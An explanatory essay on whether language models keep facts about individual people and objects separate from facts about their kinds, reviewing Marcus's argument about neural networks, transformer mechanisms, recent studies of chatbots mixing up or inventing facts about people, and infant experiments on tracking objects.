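# Do language models track individual entities separately from the categories they belong to?

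## Individuals, kinds and what it takes to track an individual

People know things about kinds, such as dogs, and about individuals, such as one particular dog, and the two can differ without contradiction. Someone who lives with a three-legged dog still believes that dogs have four legs. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, clearly contain a lot of both kinds of information. It is much less clear whether they keep the two separate, so that a fact about one person doesn't get mixed up with what is common among similar people. This matters most for real people, because chatbots have written false biographies of them.

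In *The Algebraic Mind*, Gary Marcus (2001) takes the dog example further by imagining that the owner lives alone with the dog in a log cabin. Nearly every time the owner sees a dog, it has three legs, yet the owner does not come to think that three legs is normal, because the owner is counting dogs (one with three legs, many with four) rather than sightings. Marcus cites experiments consistent with this by Barsalou, Huttenlocher and Lamberts (1998), in which participants looked at a series of drawings, several of which appeared identical. Participants who believed that the identical drawings showed different members of a category gave the repeated drawing more weight the more often it appeared. The repetitions made no difference to participants who believed that they were seeing the same member each time. So even knowledge of kinds depends on keeping count of individuals. A language model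 that only counted sentences would base its representation of a typical dog on the dogs people write about most.

A kind is a category that many things can belong to: dog, actor, British person. An individual is one particular thing or person, such as Fido or the actor Harry Shearer. AI researchers usually call an individual an "entity". English speakers can talk about kinds using generics, sentences such as "tigers are striped", which Leslie, in *Generics*, defines as general claims about kinds and not about particular individuals. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* show that generics tolerate exceptions (an albino raven does not refute "ravens are black") and that whether people accept them does not depend only on how many members of the kind have the property. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", though only about one tick in a hundred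 does, and reject "humans are right-handed", though more than nine in ten are. Some properties, such as being extinct, can be true only of a kind like the dodo and not of any individual.

Language models do reasonably well with kinds, and the main doubt is whether they can track individuals. Every model tested in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) rated statements about common properties, such as "kangaroos have pouches", as truer than statements about rarer ones, such as "professors are absent-minded".

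Marcus names two abilities that knowledge of individuals makes possible. Individuation is picking out distinct individuals of a kind, such as this cup and that cup, rather than an undivided amount of cup. Identification over time is judging whether something met now is the same individual as something met before, such as yesterday's cup. It requires individuation and also depends on the kind under which the individual is considered. Descartes stopped existing as a person when he died, but as a physical object he lasted until his body decomposed.

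### The parts of a language model

A language model works on word pieces, which are short strings of letters, often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rare surnames. The model turns each piece into a list of numbers, then revises every list at each of its layers, of which a typical large model has several dozen. The list for one word piece at one layer is called a hidden state. In the earliest layers it reflects little more than the piece itself, and in later layers it carries information about the surrounding text. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 2 7B, an open model made by Meta. The hidden states for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together at layer 0 but have separated by layer 8.

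Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information from earlier word pieces to later ones, so the hidden state for "she" can include information from a name three lines back. The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. Researchers often describe it as a key-value store, in which a pattern in the hidden state is the key and what the layer adds in response is the value. In this useful simplification, the hidden state at the end of "Astrid Lindgren" picks up "writer" and "Swedish" as it passes through the model's layers.

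A language model is trained mainly to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what its layers do, to make the true continuation more probable. Developers then train the model further to turn it into a chatbot. Nobody gives the model a list of people, and the basic objective makes no reference to individuals. If a model has a separate record of Astrid Lindgren, that is because such a record helped to predict text. Marcus argued in 2001 that the standard neural networks of the day had no way to form such records.

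### Stored knowledge and the text at hand

Whether a model tracks individuals can be two separate questions. One is whether the knowledge stored in its weights during training separates an individual from others of the same kind, such as Astrid Lindgren from other Swedish writers. The other is whether the model tracks who is who, and what has happened to whom, through the text it is given.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, test whether models can track entities using only the text they are given. Their texts put an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1 and so on, then describe changes (someone puts a watch into Box 1, someone takes a jar out of Box 2), and the model has to complete a sentence about what one box contains. Training cannot supply the answer, because the boxes exist only in that text. A model could do this perfectly without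 lasting information about any person, or it could store thousands of accurate biographies and still fail to follow a short story. Success at the task also does not show that a model keeps a running record of each box, since Tang and colleagues found that their models mostly gathered the relevant statements once the question arrived.

The two sources of information also interfere with each other. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested this with the names of 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia. Wang and Song put each name into short texts about an ordinary person and told Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna to label that person's occupation, age and country using only the text. When the text contradicted the celebrity's life, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, the models never used the stored facts. When the text gave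 no relevant facts, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17 percent of the time, while Claude and Gemini always declined to give one. Given only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her an entertainer. It stopped supplying celebrities' occupations when Wang and Song added a sentence warning that the person might only share a celebrity's name. An experiment on reading can therefore accidentally measure stored knowledge, so experimenters who want to study reading alone do better with invented people or numbered boxes.

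### Six tests

Tracking an individual takes several abilities, and a system might have some of them without the rest. Six tests separate them.

1. Distinctness: two members of a kind with the same properties stay two. Felix and Morris are both whiskered, four-legged cats, and they are still not one cat.
2. Persistence: an individual stays the same one when its properties change. In the film *Face/Off* a killer has surgery to look like the detective pursuing him, and the audience goes on treating him as the killer.
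3. Independence from the name: facts survive an alias or a change of name. Whatever is true of the morning star is true of the evening star, since both are Venus.
4. Selective update: changing one individual leaves the others alone. Hearing that Aunt Esther won the lottery gives nobody a reason to think that Aunt Elaine did.
5. Defaults with exceptions: an individual inherits what is typical of its kind unless one knows something specific. Fido has three legs, but he is presumably as hairy as other dogs.
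6. Noticing that no record exists: for a name somebody has just made up, the right response is that one has nothing on such a person.

The cats, the killer and the aunts are Marcus's examples. The stars come from the logician Gottlob Frege. In his theory, which *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, the two expressions refer to the same object but differ in sense, roughly the way each presents it. A person can understand both names without knowing that they refer to the same object. One name can also refer to different individuals. Sakata and colleagues point out that "Obama" may mean Barack or Michelle, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are one team. A system that stored facts purely by the spelling of names would merge the Obamas, failing on distinctness, and split the rugby team, failing on independence from the name.

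Persistence rules out another simple design, in which a record is just a bundle of descriptions and belongs to whoever fits them best. Many philosophers instead use the idea of mental files. In the version that *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) takes largely from François Recanati, a person keeps a file on an individual and adds to it over time. The file is about that individual because of a relation to the individual, with perception as the standard case, even if something else matches all its contents. So a file on the killer can contain the wrong face and still be a file on the killer. (Psychologists have a similar, more modest idea, the object file, for tracking a thing as it moves.) A model that learns from text has to rely mostly on names and descriptions, which the second and third tests vary.

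Defaults with exceptions is the test with the longest history in AI, where logicians have worked since around 1980 on reasoning that further information can overturn. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on such patterns, including the one about Fido's hair. They also used invented kinds to check that models were not just relying on familiar facts. For example, if zarpies live in the ocean and Sue is a zarpie, can one reasonably infer that Sue lives in the ocean? On the patterns that experts agree about, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, got more than 96 percent right, while several others did no better than chance.

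A second version of the questions, which asked whether a conclusion follows deductively, exposed a weakness. "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" do not entail that Chuck is cute, since some cats may not be, but on the simplest pattern the models answered correctly only about a quarter of the time on average. Either they took "cats are cute" to mean that all cats are, or they missed the difference between a reasonable inference and a strict one. A system that read generics as universal would treat a three-legged dog as contradicting "dogs have four legs". Still, when the question stated the exception, the models averaged 87 percent, so they usually did let the specific fact override the generalization. These results concern only premises supplied in the question, and leave open whether a model's stored facts about a real person override what is typical in the same way.

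Wang and Song ran the last test on recent models. They showed each model the celebrities' names and made-up control names matched to them for region and gender, asked whether it recognized a specific real person, and told it not to guess. The models recognized between 93 and 99 percent of the celebrities. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also claimed to recognize 5 percent of the control names, GPT-5.6 Luna about 15 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 percent. Some of these claims may be true, because the screening removed only well-documented people and a few of the remaining names may belong to minor public figures.

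### Why a correct answer does not settle the matter

A language model asked where Astrid Lindgren was born will probably give the correct answer, Sweden. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) uses this example to show that a correct answer proves little about how the model produced it. The model may have a record of Lindgren, or it may have guessed from a kind she belongs to, people with Swedish-sounding names, who are mostly born in Sweden. It may also be completing a familiar string of words, in the way that "was born in" tends to prompt "London" whoever the sentence is about.

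Saynova and colleagues looked for these shortcuts in 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes correctly. Earlier researchers had treated these as facts the model recalls. To detect guesses from the name, Saynova and colleagues asked the model in which country or city the name was common. To detect word association, they replaced the subject with "he", "she" or "it". If either test produced the same answer as before, they flagged the fact. They flagged 510 facts, and only about 478 of the rest were about subjects well known enough for the model to have plausibly memorized them. The name test applied only to the 205 facts about people, and it flagged the great majority of those. A flag shows only that a shortcut could have produced the answer, since a model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace and also associate the name Astrid with Sweden. Correct answers from newer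 models are ambiguous in the same way, but the proportions will not carry over, because GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards.

Invented people make the shortcuts visible because no record of them can exist. GPT-2 XL confidently made the nonexistent Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan. It also connected a fictitious Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Such guesses can be accurate enough to be useful. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) predicts a stranger's nationality by having a model recall famous people with the same name and pooling their nationalities. To score well, the model needs records of the famous people but not of the stranger.

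Comparison names can rule out some of these explanations. Wang and Song found that GPT-5.6 Luna filled in celebrities' occupations from memory, but the effect vanished when they ran the same texts with names that shared only the celebrity's first name or only the surname. A guess from the sound of the name would have survived at least some of those swaps, so the information is tied to the full name. But the model might only be linking the string "Sheryl Crow" to the word "singer", with no record of a person. The difference is partly one of degree, and a set of associations that passed all six tests should count as a record. A link to the string alone, however, should fail when a question describes Crow without naming her or concerns a different Sheryl Crow.

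## The argument that neural networks represent kinds but not individuals

Marcus directed his argument at multilayer perceptrons, the networks that cognitive scientists nearly always had in mind when they debated whether the mind manipulates symbols. He favored exploring other designs and wrote that he could not rule out ones not yet proposed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came 16 years later. In 2025, Marcus applied his argument to chatbots' false statements about people, but parts of the argument depend on features of the older networks that transformers do not share.

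A multilayer perceptron has a row of input nodes, one or more rows of hidden nodes and a row of output nodes. Each node holds a number, its activation. The programmer decides what each input node stands for and sets its activation to match. For example, a furry thing gets a 1 on the "furry" node and a bald one gets a 0. Every other node multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the results and converts the sum into its own activation. Marcus points out in an earlier chapter, *Multilayer Perceptrons*, that the network computes only with the numbers. The programmer's labels matter because they determine which numbers go in.

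### Two cats, one code

In some of these networks, each input node stands for a kind, such as cat or dog. In others, each input node stands for a property, such as having whiskers, and the code for a cat is the set of nodes for its properties. Felix and Morris are cats with the same properties, so they get the same code either way. The output depends only on the input and the weights, so identical codes produce identical outputs whatever the weights are. Training changes only the weights, so it cannot make the network output "asleep" for Felix and "awake" for Morris.

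Trouble also arises when both horses are present at once, which Marcus calls the two-horses problem. If features X, Y and Z represent one horse, they also represent its twin, so activating the features of both horses gives the same result as activating those of either one. Using stronger activations for two horses than for one would be ambiguous, because modelers commonly use activation strength to show how confident the network is that a feature is present. A strong signal might mean two horses seen dimly or one horse seen clearly.

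The people who built these networks knew about this difficulty. Donald Norman described it in his chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the book that made neural networks popular in psychology. If John eats a sandwich and Helene eats a sandwich, a system has to treat these as different sandwiches. Norman thought the networks were very good at general properties and at filling in default values, but that "keeping individual instances separate seems much harder". Both the strength and the weakness arise because things with similar codes share weights, which means that whatever the network learns about one of them extends to the rest.

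Marcus argues that giving Felix a node of his own, as Geoffrey Hinton had done for each relative in a network that learned family relationships, would not solve the problem. Labeling a node "Felix" does not explain what makes it respond to Felix. A node that detects Felix-shaped things is an ordinary pattern detector, so it will also respond to Felix's identical twin. To respond to Felix in disguise and ignore the twin, the node would need spatiotemporal information, meaning where Felix is and what path he took to get there. The mechanism supplying that information, rather than the node, would be what tracks Felix.

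Distinct codes also fail to keep facts separate if they overlap. Marcus trained a small network on facts about 16 people, each represented by a combination of four features, and then taught it that one of them, Esther, had won the lottery. The average activation of the "won the lottery" node for the other 15 people rose from 0.009 to 0.657. Marcus counted anything above 0.5 as a conclusion that the person had won. The network failed to update Esther alone because the training changed weights that she shared with everyone else.

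### The bear named Zavy

Marcus's main example comes from experiments by the psychologist Cristina Sorrentino. An experimenter shows a three-year-old a stuffed bear wearing a colorful bib and says, "This is Zavy." The experimenter then moves the bear, takes off its bib, puts an identical bear in the old spot, and puts the bib on the second bear. When asked which one is Zavy, three-year-olds, like adults, point to the first bear, which they have followed, even though the second now matches what they saw when they learned the name.

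Marcus cites a 1998 version of this work. An earlier report, *Preschoolers and Adults Interpret Proper Nouns as Labels for Particular Individuals* (Sorrentino, 1997), gives figures for 16 three-year-olds and 11 adults. With toy animals, children chose the original 94 percent of the time and adults 90 percent. With artifacts, such as a shoe wearing a colorful clip, the figures fell to 38 and 33 percent, and people usually chose the new object with the clip instead. Sorrentino concludes that they took "zavy" to mean something like "clipped", or a variety of shoe. They could have done this without losing track of the original shoe, since few people name shoes. So people can attach a new word to an individual, but whether they do depends on what kind of thing it is.

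A simplified network shows why a multilayer perceptron gets the bears wrong. Suppose that three input nodes (furry, wearing a bib, in the center) connect directly to a "Zavy" node that adds up what it receives, and that all the weights start at zero. A standard learning procedure, the delta rule, adjusts each weight after an example as follows:

change in weight = learning rate × (target − output) × activation of the input node

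When the network receives the first bear together with its name, the three inputs (fur, bib and central position) are all 1, and the target is 1. The three weights increase equally until each is one third and the output reaches 1. In the test, the second bear is furry, has a bib and is in the center, so the output for it is 1. The first bear is still furry but no longer has the bib or the central position, so its output is one third.

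Marcus's own network was larger, with eight input nodes, four hidden nodes and an output node for each of four invented words, but it gave the same result. The second bear activated the "Zavy" node at 0.930, while the original bear activated it at 0.797. Adding location to the inputs makes matters worse, because the network then associates the name with the place where the bear was sitting. It cannot revise that association as the bear moves without another lesson in which somebody names the bear.

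The simulation is a slightly unfair comparison with children. The children watched the experimenter move the bear and swap the bib, while the network received one snapshot from the beginning and one of each bear from the end. A child who had left the room in between would have good reason to choose the bear in the bib. The simulation does show that this design has no way to use the missing information, because the network responds to each snapshot separately. A fairer comparison would need a network with some memory of what came before.

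### The same object or a duplicate

Psychologists were using networks with memory to model object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Marcus objects that these models left out the main idea, which is being able to represent the difference between an object that has persisted and a duplicate that has replaced it, even when the two look the same. If someone swaps a cup of coffee for an identical-looking one while its owner looks away, the owner sees the same thing as if nobody had touched it.

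Yuko Munakata and colleagues built one of the models in 1997. Its 14 input nodes cover seven positions in a front plane, where a screen slides back and forth, and seven in a back plane, where there may be a ball. A node is on only if something is visible at its position. The network predicts the next view from each view it receives, and a layer that feeds back into itself preserves some trace of earlier views. It learns to predict that a ball will reappear once the screen has moved on. Marcus trained a network of the same design on 13 similar scenes and tested it on a fourteenth. It made odd errors, such as predicting that the object would be visible through the screen.

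Mareschal, Plunkett and Harris (1995), in *Developing Object Permanence*, built a network with three separate modules. One learns to recognize an object by its features wherever it appears. Another ignores the features and predicts where the object will go next from a fading record of its recent positions. The third combines their results to determine whether the simulated infant reaches for the object, since it is supposed to reach for only two of the four objects. The position module can follow an object behind a screen and predict when it will come out. The network therefore uses spatiotemporal information better than Marcus's description suggests. But it identifies an object only by its features, so every module would treat a duplicate that emerged on schedule as the same object.

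Both networks receive only what is visible as input, and a secret swap leaves that input unchanged. They must therefore respond the same way whether or not a swap occurs, and no amount of training can teach them the difference. Marcus adds that they also could not distinguish surprise at one object changing its appearance from surprise at a different object taking its place.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because the owner of the coffee, after looking away, sees the same things whether or not someone swaps it, and so can be fooled too. Marcus accepts this, and says that only an omniscient system could always tell. But he argues that people can at least consider both possibilities and use other knowledge to choose between them. For example, someone back from vacation can ask whether a burglar might have replaced the recliner with an exact copy. Neither network can consider the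 equivalent possibility, because it has no state that means "another ball just like it".

But neither network needed to represent individuals. Mareschal and colleagues showed theirs one object at a time, and the correct prediction never depended on whether a ball was the original. By contrast, if a toy goes into one of two identical boxes and both boxes then move around, predicting which box contains the toy requires following the boxes. The inputs also differ according to which box the toy went into, so a network with memory could in principle learn from such scenes. Marcus's proof covers only cases in which no input, at any time, helps distinguish the individuals.

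### A record for every individual

Marcus proposes giving every individual its own record, as in a database. When a system encounters an individual, it either finds the existing record or opens a new one. Three models of infants' understanding of objects already worked roughly like this. Tony Simon's model (1998) simulates an experiment in which infants watch dolls disappear behind a screen. Each doll's record contains its properties and an arbitrary number that identifies it. A built-in rule opens a record for any object that lacks one, and another rule marks the object as hidden when something covers it. The record remains while the object is hidden, so the model still represents two identical dolls behind a screen as separate objects.

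Simple databases are too rigid for what people know about each other. An early computer address book had a field for an office telephone but none for a cell phone, and no way to add one. People add fields whenever they need them. Someone who has only just found out what Pokémon cards are can immediately remember that a sister owns 11. Marcus therefore suggests that the mind stores separate propositions, each of which links an individual to a fact. His example is the Clintons' cat:

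- Cat #32 has the name Socks.
- Cat #32 belongs to person #17.
- Cat #32 likes tuna fish.
- Cat #32 is hiding in cabinet #254.

The cabinet has an identifier too, so further propositions can place it in a room and name that room. The number 32 means nothing in itself, so the identifier can stay fixed while the cat's properties and name change. When a friend called Samuel changes his name to Mark, one proposition changes and the rest of what people know about him stays the same. Marcus also wants a marker, which could be a single bit, to show whether a code stands for an individual or a kind. He sketches how brain circuits might store such propositions, but calls those suggestions speculative.

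In principle, this scheme satisfies most of the six tests. Two cats have two numbers, an alias is an extra proposition, and a fact about Esther goes into Esther's record alone. But the scheme does not explain how a system decides that the cat in front of it is cat #32, which is often the hard part. Under Simon's rule, the system opens a record for any object that does not have one, which assumes that it can already tell whether it has encountered the object before. Marcus acknowledges that a system might open a second record for someone who already has one if it fails to recognize them.

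### The argument applied to transformers

A transformer takes word pieces as input, so "Felix" and "Morris" are different inputs even if the text describes the two cats in identical terms. No programmer has decided which of these inputs stand for individuals, unlike with the Felix node that Marcus criticized for assuming what it should explain. The names are in the text, and a model that ignored the difference between them would predict the next word badly. So the premise that the inputs are identical fails when people have different names, as they do in most of the cases that matter in biographies.

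The argument that neural networks represent kinds but not individuals still partly applies to language models, because nothing in the input marks "Felix" as standing for an individual and "cat" as standing for a kind. Many cats and people are also called Felix, so the name is usually a good guide to which individual is meant, but it sometimes suggests the wrong one.

The two-horses problem takes a different form in a transformer. A multilayer perceptron has to represent both horses on the same set of nodes, whereas a transformer computes a separate hidden state for every word piece and also has information about their order. In "one horse stood by the gate and another by the well", the two horses therefore have separate hidden states. Attention can carry information forward from each, so that the hidden state for "gate" reflects the first horse and the one for "well" reflects the second.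 The same mechanism keeps Norman's sandwiches separate, linking one to John and the other to Helene.

However, the transformer separates mentions. A story that mentions one horse nine times produces nine sets of hidden states, and nothing in the architecture groups them together. This is the opposite of the problem with Marcus's networks, which had too few places to represent two horses separately. Telling individuals apart requires almost no learning, at least when the text mentions each one separately, but the transformer has to learn to identify the same individual over time. Attention makes this possible because it lets the model retrieve an earlier mention when processing a later one. The models that Tang and colleagues tested with numbered boxes mostly worked this way.

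The same mechanism removes the obstacle in the Zavy simulation. If someone describes the whole experiment in words, the naming, the move and the exchange of the bib all remain available to a transformer when it is asked the question. It can in principle work out which bear is Zavy with no change to its weights and no second naming. It can also in principle distinguish persistence from replacement, because a written report that somebody swapped the cups changes its input, whereas a secret swap did not change the input to the object-permanence networks.

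References to different individuals can still produce identical inputs. A transformer's hidden state at any point depends only on its weights and the text so far. If two passages match word for word through the name John Smith, but one writer means a bishop and the other a plumber, the hidden states at the name also match. They can differ only once the text gives some clue about which man is meant. The same problem arises with identical unnamed objects. If two identical mugs are on a table, Ana fills one and Ben picks one up, the text does not establish whether Ben's mug is full.

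A human reader with only the same words could do no better, so these cases do not show a weakness specific to neural networks. A database would not help, because nothing in the text indicates which record to open. Readers often have evidence from outside the text, such as who sent the letter or which mug they saw Ben take, and a model that learns from text alone has less of it. In these cases a model should leave the matter open rather than confidently give the plumber the bishop's career.

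Marcus's worry still applies most strongly to stored knowledge. Training a transformer still adjusts weights that store facts about many people, and no part of the network is reserved for Esther. The model could therefore wrongly apply a fact about one person to another, as happened in the lottery simulation. We can't infer how often this happens from that simulation, which had only three hidden nodes to represent 16 people. A large model's hidden states contain thousands of numbers, which leaves far more room to represent people separately, but training is not guaranteed to use it.

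### Whether the distinction has to be built in

Marcus also suggests that no system could learn the distinction between kinds and individuals unless it already had machinery for making it. He compares this to color vision. An animal without color receptors could not learn to tell apart two patches of different colors but equal brightness, and it would make no sense to model how it learns to have receptors, because they have to grow. He draws support from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that children can learn that unsupported objects fall by watching them fall only if they recognize the object that fell as the one that lost its support. Otherwise they would learn only that events of one sort follow events of another.

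The comparison holds when nothing in the inputs marks the difference, as with a secret swap, but language often marks it. English speakers say "the same cup" and "another cup", and they use names differently from nouns for kinds. The children in the bear studies relied on such cues. Marcus notes that when the experimenter says "This is a zavy", with the article, the children apply the word to both bears. Training a system to predict text favors learning these differences, because the next words often depend on them.

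Defenders of neural networks in psychology, who call themselves connectionists, have a more general reply. Training also shapes a network's hidden layers, which can come to represent things that no single input node encodes. This answers Marcus only if the inputs differ. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Paul Smolensky argued that a network satisfying many soft numerical constraints can behave almost as if it followed hard rules, with occasional departures. By that reasoning, a model with no built-in marker for individuals might still distinguish them from kinds most of the time. It would probably make more mistakes where the evidence was thin, as with people about whom little has been written.

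In *Binding and Type-Token Problems in Human Vision*, Kanwisher agrees that networks have trouble distinguishing two instances of the same type, a task that is trivial for symbol-manipulating programs. But she suggests that this may be an advantage in a model of human vision, since people make similar errors. This is a good defense of networks as models of human psychology, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a chatbot to keep facts about two people separate.

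Transformers do not fully settle the dispute, because their designers gave them a separate hidden state for every word piece and a way to retrieve earlier ones. Marcus could fairly count this as a concession. The designers did not build in a record for each individual or a marker that separates individuals from kinds, so if transformers reliably distinguish the two, they must have learned to do so. The strong claim that this is impossible would then be false, though the weaker claim that standard multilayer perceptrons lacked the means would still be true.

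The argument also does not show that the distinction is innate in people. Marcus only suggests that it is, and notes that an ability can appear early in life without being innate, since newborns recognize their mother's language within days. Spelke (1998) was similarly cautious about how infants come to represent objects. She thought the studies done by then had not ruled out any position between two extremes, that encounters with objects wholly shape these representations and that the representations are wholly independent of such encounters, or either extreme itself.

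## What infant experiments show about tracking particular objects and people

Infants follow objects long before they can talk, so experiments on them can show which parts of tracking individuals develop early and which require knowledge of kinds. By about four months, infants seem to recognize that there are two objects, even if the objects are identical, when they have seen where each one went. Most can't tell that there are two just from seeing that one is a duck and the other is a ball until they are about 12 months old. Psychologists disagree about the reason for the delay, and some doubt that the experiments show infants tracking individuals at all.

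### Looking times and object files

Most of these experiments measure how long an infant looks at something. An experimenter typically repeats an event until the infant gets used to it, then shows different outcomes. Infants tend to look longer at an outcome that is new or surprising. An observer times the infant's looking without being able to see the stage, and a trial ends when the infant looks away for two seconds.

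The method requires no speech or skilled movement, but infants also have preferences unrelated to surprise. They often look longer at two objects than at one, so experimenters measure that preference separately and check whether the event changed it. An infant who expects two objects may look equally long at one object and at two, and that can still count as success because surprise at seeing only one can offset the usual preference for two.

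Many psychologists explain the results using object files, an idea from research on adults. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs set it out in *The Reviewing of Object Files* (1992). In their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside shapes on a screen, the empty shapes moved, and then a letter appeared in one of them. People named the letter faster if it had appeared in that same shape before the move. Kahneman and colleagues proposed that the visual system opens a temporary file for each object, keeps the file attached by tracking the object's location, and adds the object's properties to it. This is why someone can point at the sky and say "it's a bird", then "it's a plane", and mean the same object by "it" both times.

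People can keep only a few of these files open at once, and for infants the limit is about three. In Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002), infants aged 10 and 12 months watched an experimenter put crackers one at a time into two containers, then crawled to the container they wanted. They tended to choose three crackers over two, but they chose at random between four and two. If they had been estimating amounts, four against two should have been easier than three against two. The result makes sense if each cracker needs its own file and infants have no file for the fourth.

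### Following an object by its path

Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, tested infants about four months old. Some infants saw a yellow rod move behind two narrow screens, crossing the gap between them. Others saw a yellow rod go behind the first screen and, two seconds later, an identical rod come out from behind the second, with nothing crossing the gap. An adult who sees this concludes that there are two rods, because one rod could not have reached the second screen without crossing the gap. The experimenters then removed the screens and showed the infants either one moving rod or two.

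Infants who had seen the rod cross the gap looked longer at two rods, and infants who had seen an empty gap looked longer at one, in each case the number an adult would not expect. Spelke and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 47 infants and changed the final displays so that the pattern of motion and the motor noise could not explain the result. This time every group looked longer at two rods on average, but the preference was much weaker after an empty gap than after a crossing.

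Spelke and colleagues warned against concluding that the infants had a definite number in mind. Neither group differed reliably in both experiments from infants who had not seen the event beforehand. But the two groups differed reliably from each other both times, and the only difference in what they had seen was whether anything crossed the gap. Eight other infants, who saw a rod pass behind a single wide screen that could have hidden one rod or two, showed no preference.

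The evidence is clearer at 10 months. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, used the two-screen design with toy ducks and foam balls. After seeing identical toys come out from behind separate screens, with nothing appearing in the gap between them, infants looked at a single toy for 9.3 seconds on average and at two toys for 7.5 seconds. They had not looked longer at one object than at two in the introductory trials.

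Karen Wynn's 1992 experiment, which Tony Simon's model simulated, gave five-month-olds more direct information. The infants saw a doll on a stage. A screen then came up to hide it, and a hand carried an identical doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll. Other infants saw two dolls and then watched a hand take one away, and they looked longer if two were still there. In *Object Individuation in Infancy*, Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998) point out that infants in such experiments have clear spatiotemporal information about the number of objects, because they see each object in its own place or watch it go behind the screen.

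Infants therefore seem to pass the distinctness test by four or five months, at least for objects they can follow. The rods looked alike, and so did the dolls, so the infants could not have used appearance to tell one rod or one doll from another.

Infants can also keep track of an object after they have forgotten what it looks like. In *What Do Infants Remember When They Forget?* (2011), Kibbe and Leslie hid a disk and a triangle behind separate screens, one after the other, while six-month-olds watched. They then removed the screen in front of the first object. The infants did not seem to notice if the wrong shape was there, but they were surprised if there was nothing. Their memory of the object must therefore have included more than a description of its looks. This meets only part of the persistence test, which requires them to keep treating something as the same individual after its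 properties have visibly changed.

### A duck and a ball behind one screen

Xu and Carey also tested what 10-month-olds do when they have no path to follow. A toy duck came out from one side of a wide screen and went back, and then a white ball came out from the other side and went back. This happened several times, and the infants never saw the two toys together. The experimenter then moved the screen aside to reveal either both toys or only one.

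Of the 16 infants, 15 looked longer at two toys. Their preference was no different from that of infants who had not seen the toys come out, so watching the event had apparently not led them to expect two. Another group of 10-month-olds saw both toys at once for about three seconds before watching the same event, and this was enough for them to overcome the usual preference for two objects.

The infants who failed had still noticed that the toys were different. In another experiment, infants who saw a duck come out repeatedly lost interest, while infants who saw a duck and a ball alternately kept looking. The 10-month-olds also failed with familiar objects, such as bottles and cups. By 12 months, infants mostly succeeded. In the experiment that compared the two ages, 13 of the 16 infants aged 10 months looked longer at two objects after the event, compared with four of the 16 aged 12 months.

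Xu and Carey explain this with the object-first hypothesis. Infants begin with one very general kind, the physical object, and use spatiotemporal information to count and follow its members. They acquire narrower kinds that they can use for the same purpose, such as ball or cup, only later. This order makes sense because the rules about paths are the same for all objects, whereas what a change in appearance means depends on the kind. A plant that is bigger than it was last month may well be the same plant, but a chair that is bigger is a different chair.

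Xu and Carey's preferred interpretation was that the 10-month-olds had seen an object on the left and an object on the right without deciding whether they were the same object. Adults sometimes do this too, for example when they see a leaf on the sidewalk on the way to class and a leaf in about the same place on the way back. Xu and Carey could not rule out that the infants believed there was a single object that kept changing from a duck into a ball, because the infants' usual preference for looking at two objects might have hidden any surprise at seeing two.

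Knowing words may help infants use kinds to tell objects apart. Ten-month-olds who, according to their parents, understood at least two of the words "ball," "bottle," "book" and "cup" looked equally long at one object and at two. Those who understood one word or none still looked longer at two. The comparison involved only 23 infants, and it cannot show whether learning words helps infants acquire kinds or acquiring kinds helps them learn words. But *The emergence of kind-based object individuation in infancy* (Xu, Carey and Quint, 2004) describes a later experiment by Xu in which nine-month-olds succeeded if the experimenter said "a duck" and "a ball" as the toys appeared. Giving the toys different sounds did not help.

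Looking times give only indirect evidence that an infant thinks something is missing, so Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor let infants search by hand (*Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy*, 2000). The infants could reach into a box through a slit in stretchy fabric but could not see inside. An experimenter took out a toy telephone, put it back, and then did the same with a small book. She secretly removed one toy through the back of the box, let the infant find the other, and took that away too. An infant who believed the box held a second toy should have kept reaching for it.

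Among the 12-month-olds, 12 of 16 reached into the box more often than when they had seen only one toy. Among the 10-month-olds, only four of 16 did. Infants of both ages searched for the missing toy if they had seen both toys side by side. Infants usually succeed at searching by hand later than in looking-time experiments, because searching requires them to remember an object and act on the memory. Here they succeeded at searching no later, which suggests that the change around the first birthday is more than a general improvement in memory or coordination.

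Xu and colleagues found limits to the 12-month-olds' success when they repeated the single-screen experiment with objects that differed in only some respects. Infants did not expect two objects when they saw a red ball and a green ball, or a small ball and a large one, even when the difference was extreme, as with a small ball covered in colored hexagons and a large, red, glittery one. They did expect two objects when they saw a cup and a ball with the same colors and pattern, but not when they saw two cups of different shapes, one with a lid and two handles and the other with no lid and one handle.

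Xu and colleagues tentatively concluded that 12-month-olds were using kinds. The infants might instead have been responding to bigger differences in shape, since a cup and a ball differ more in shape than two cups do. But this is less likely because both pairs of shapes held the infants' attention about equally well.

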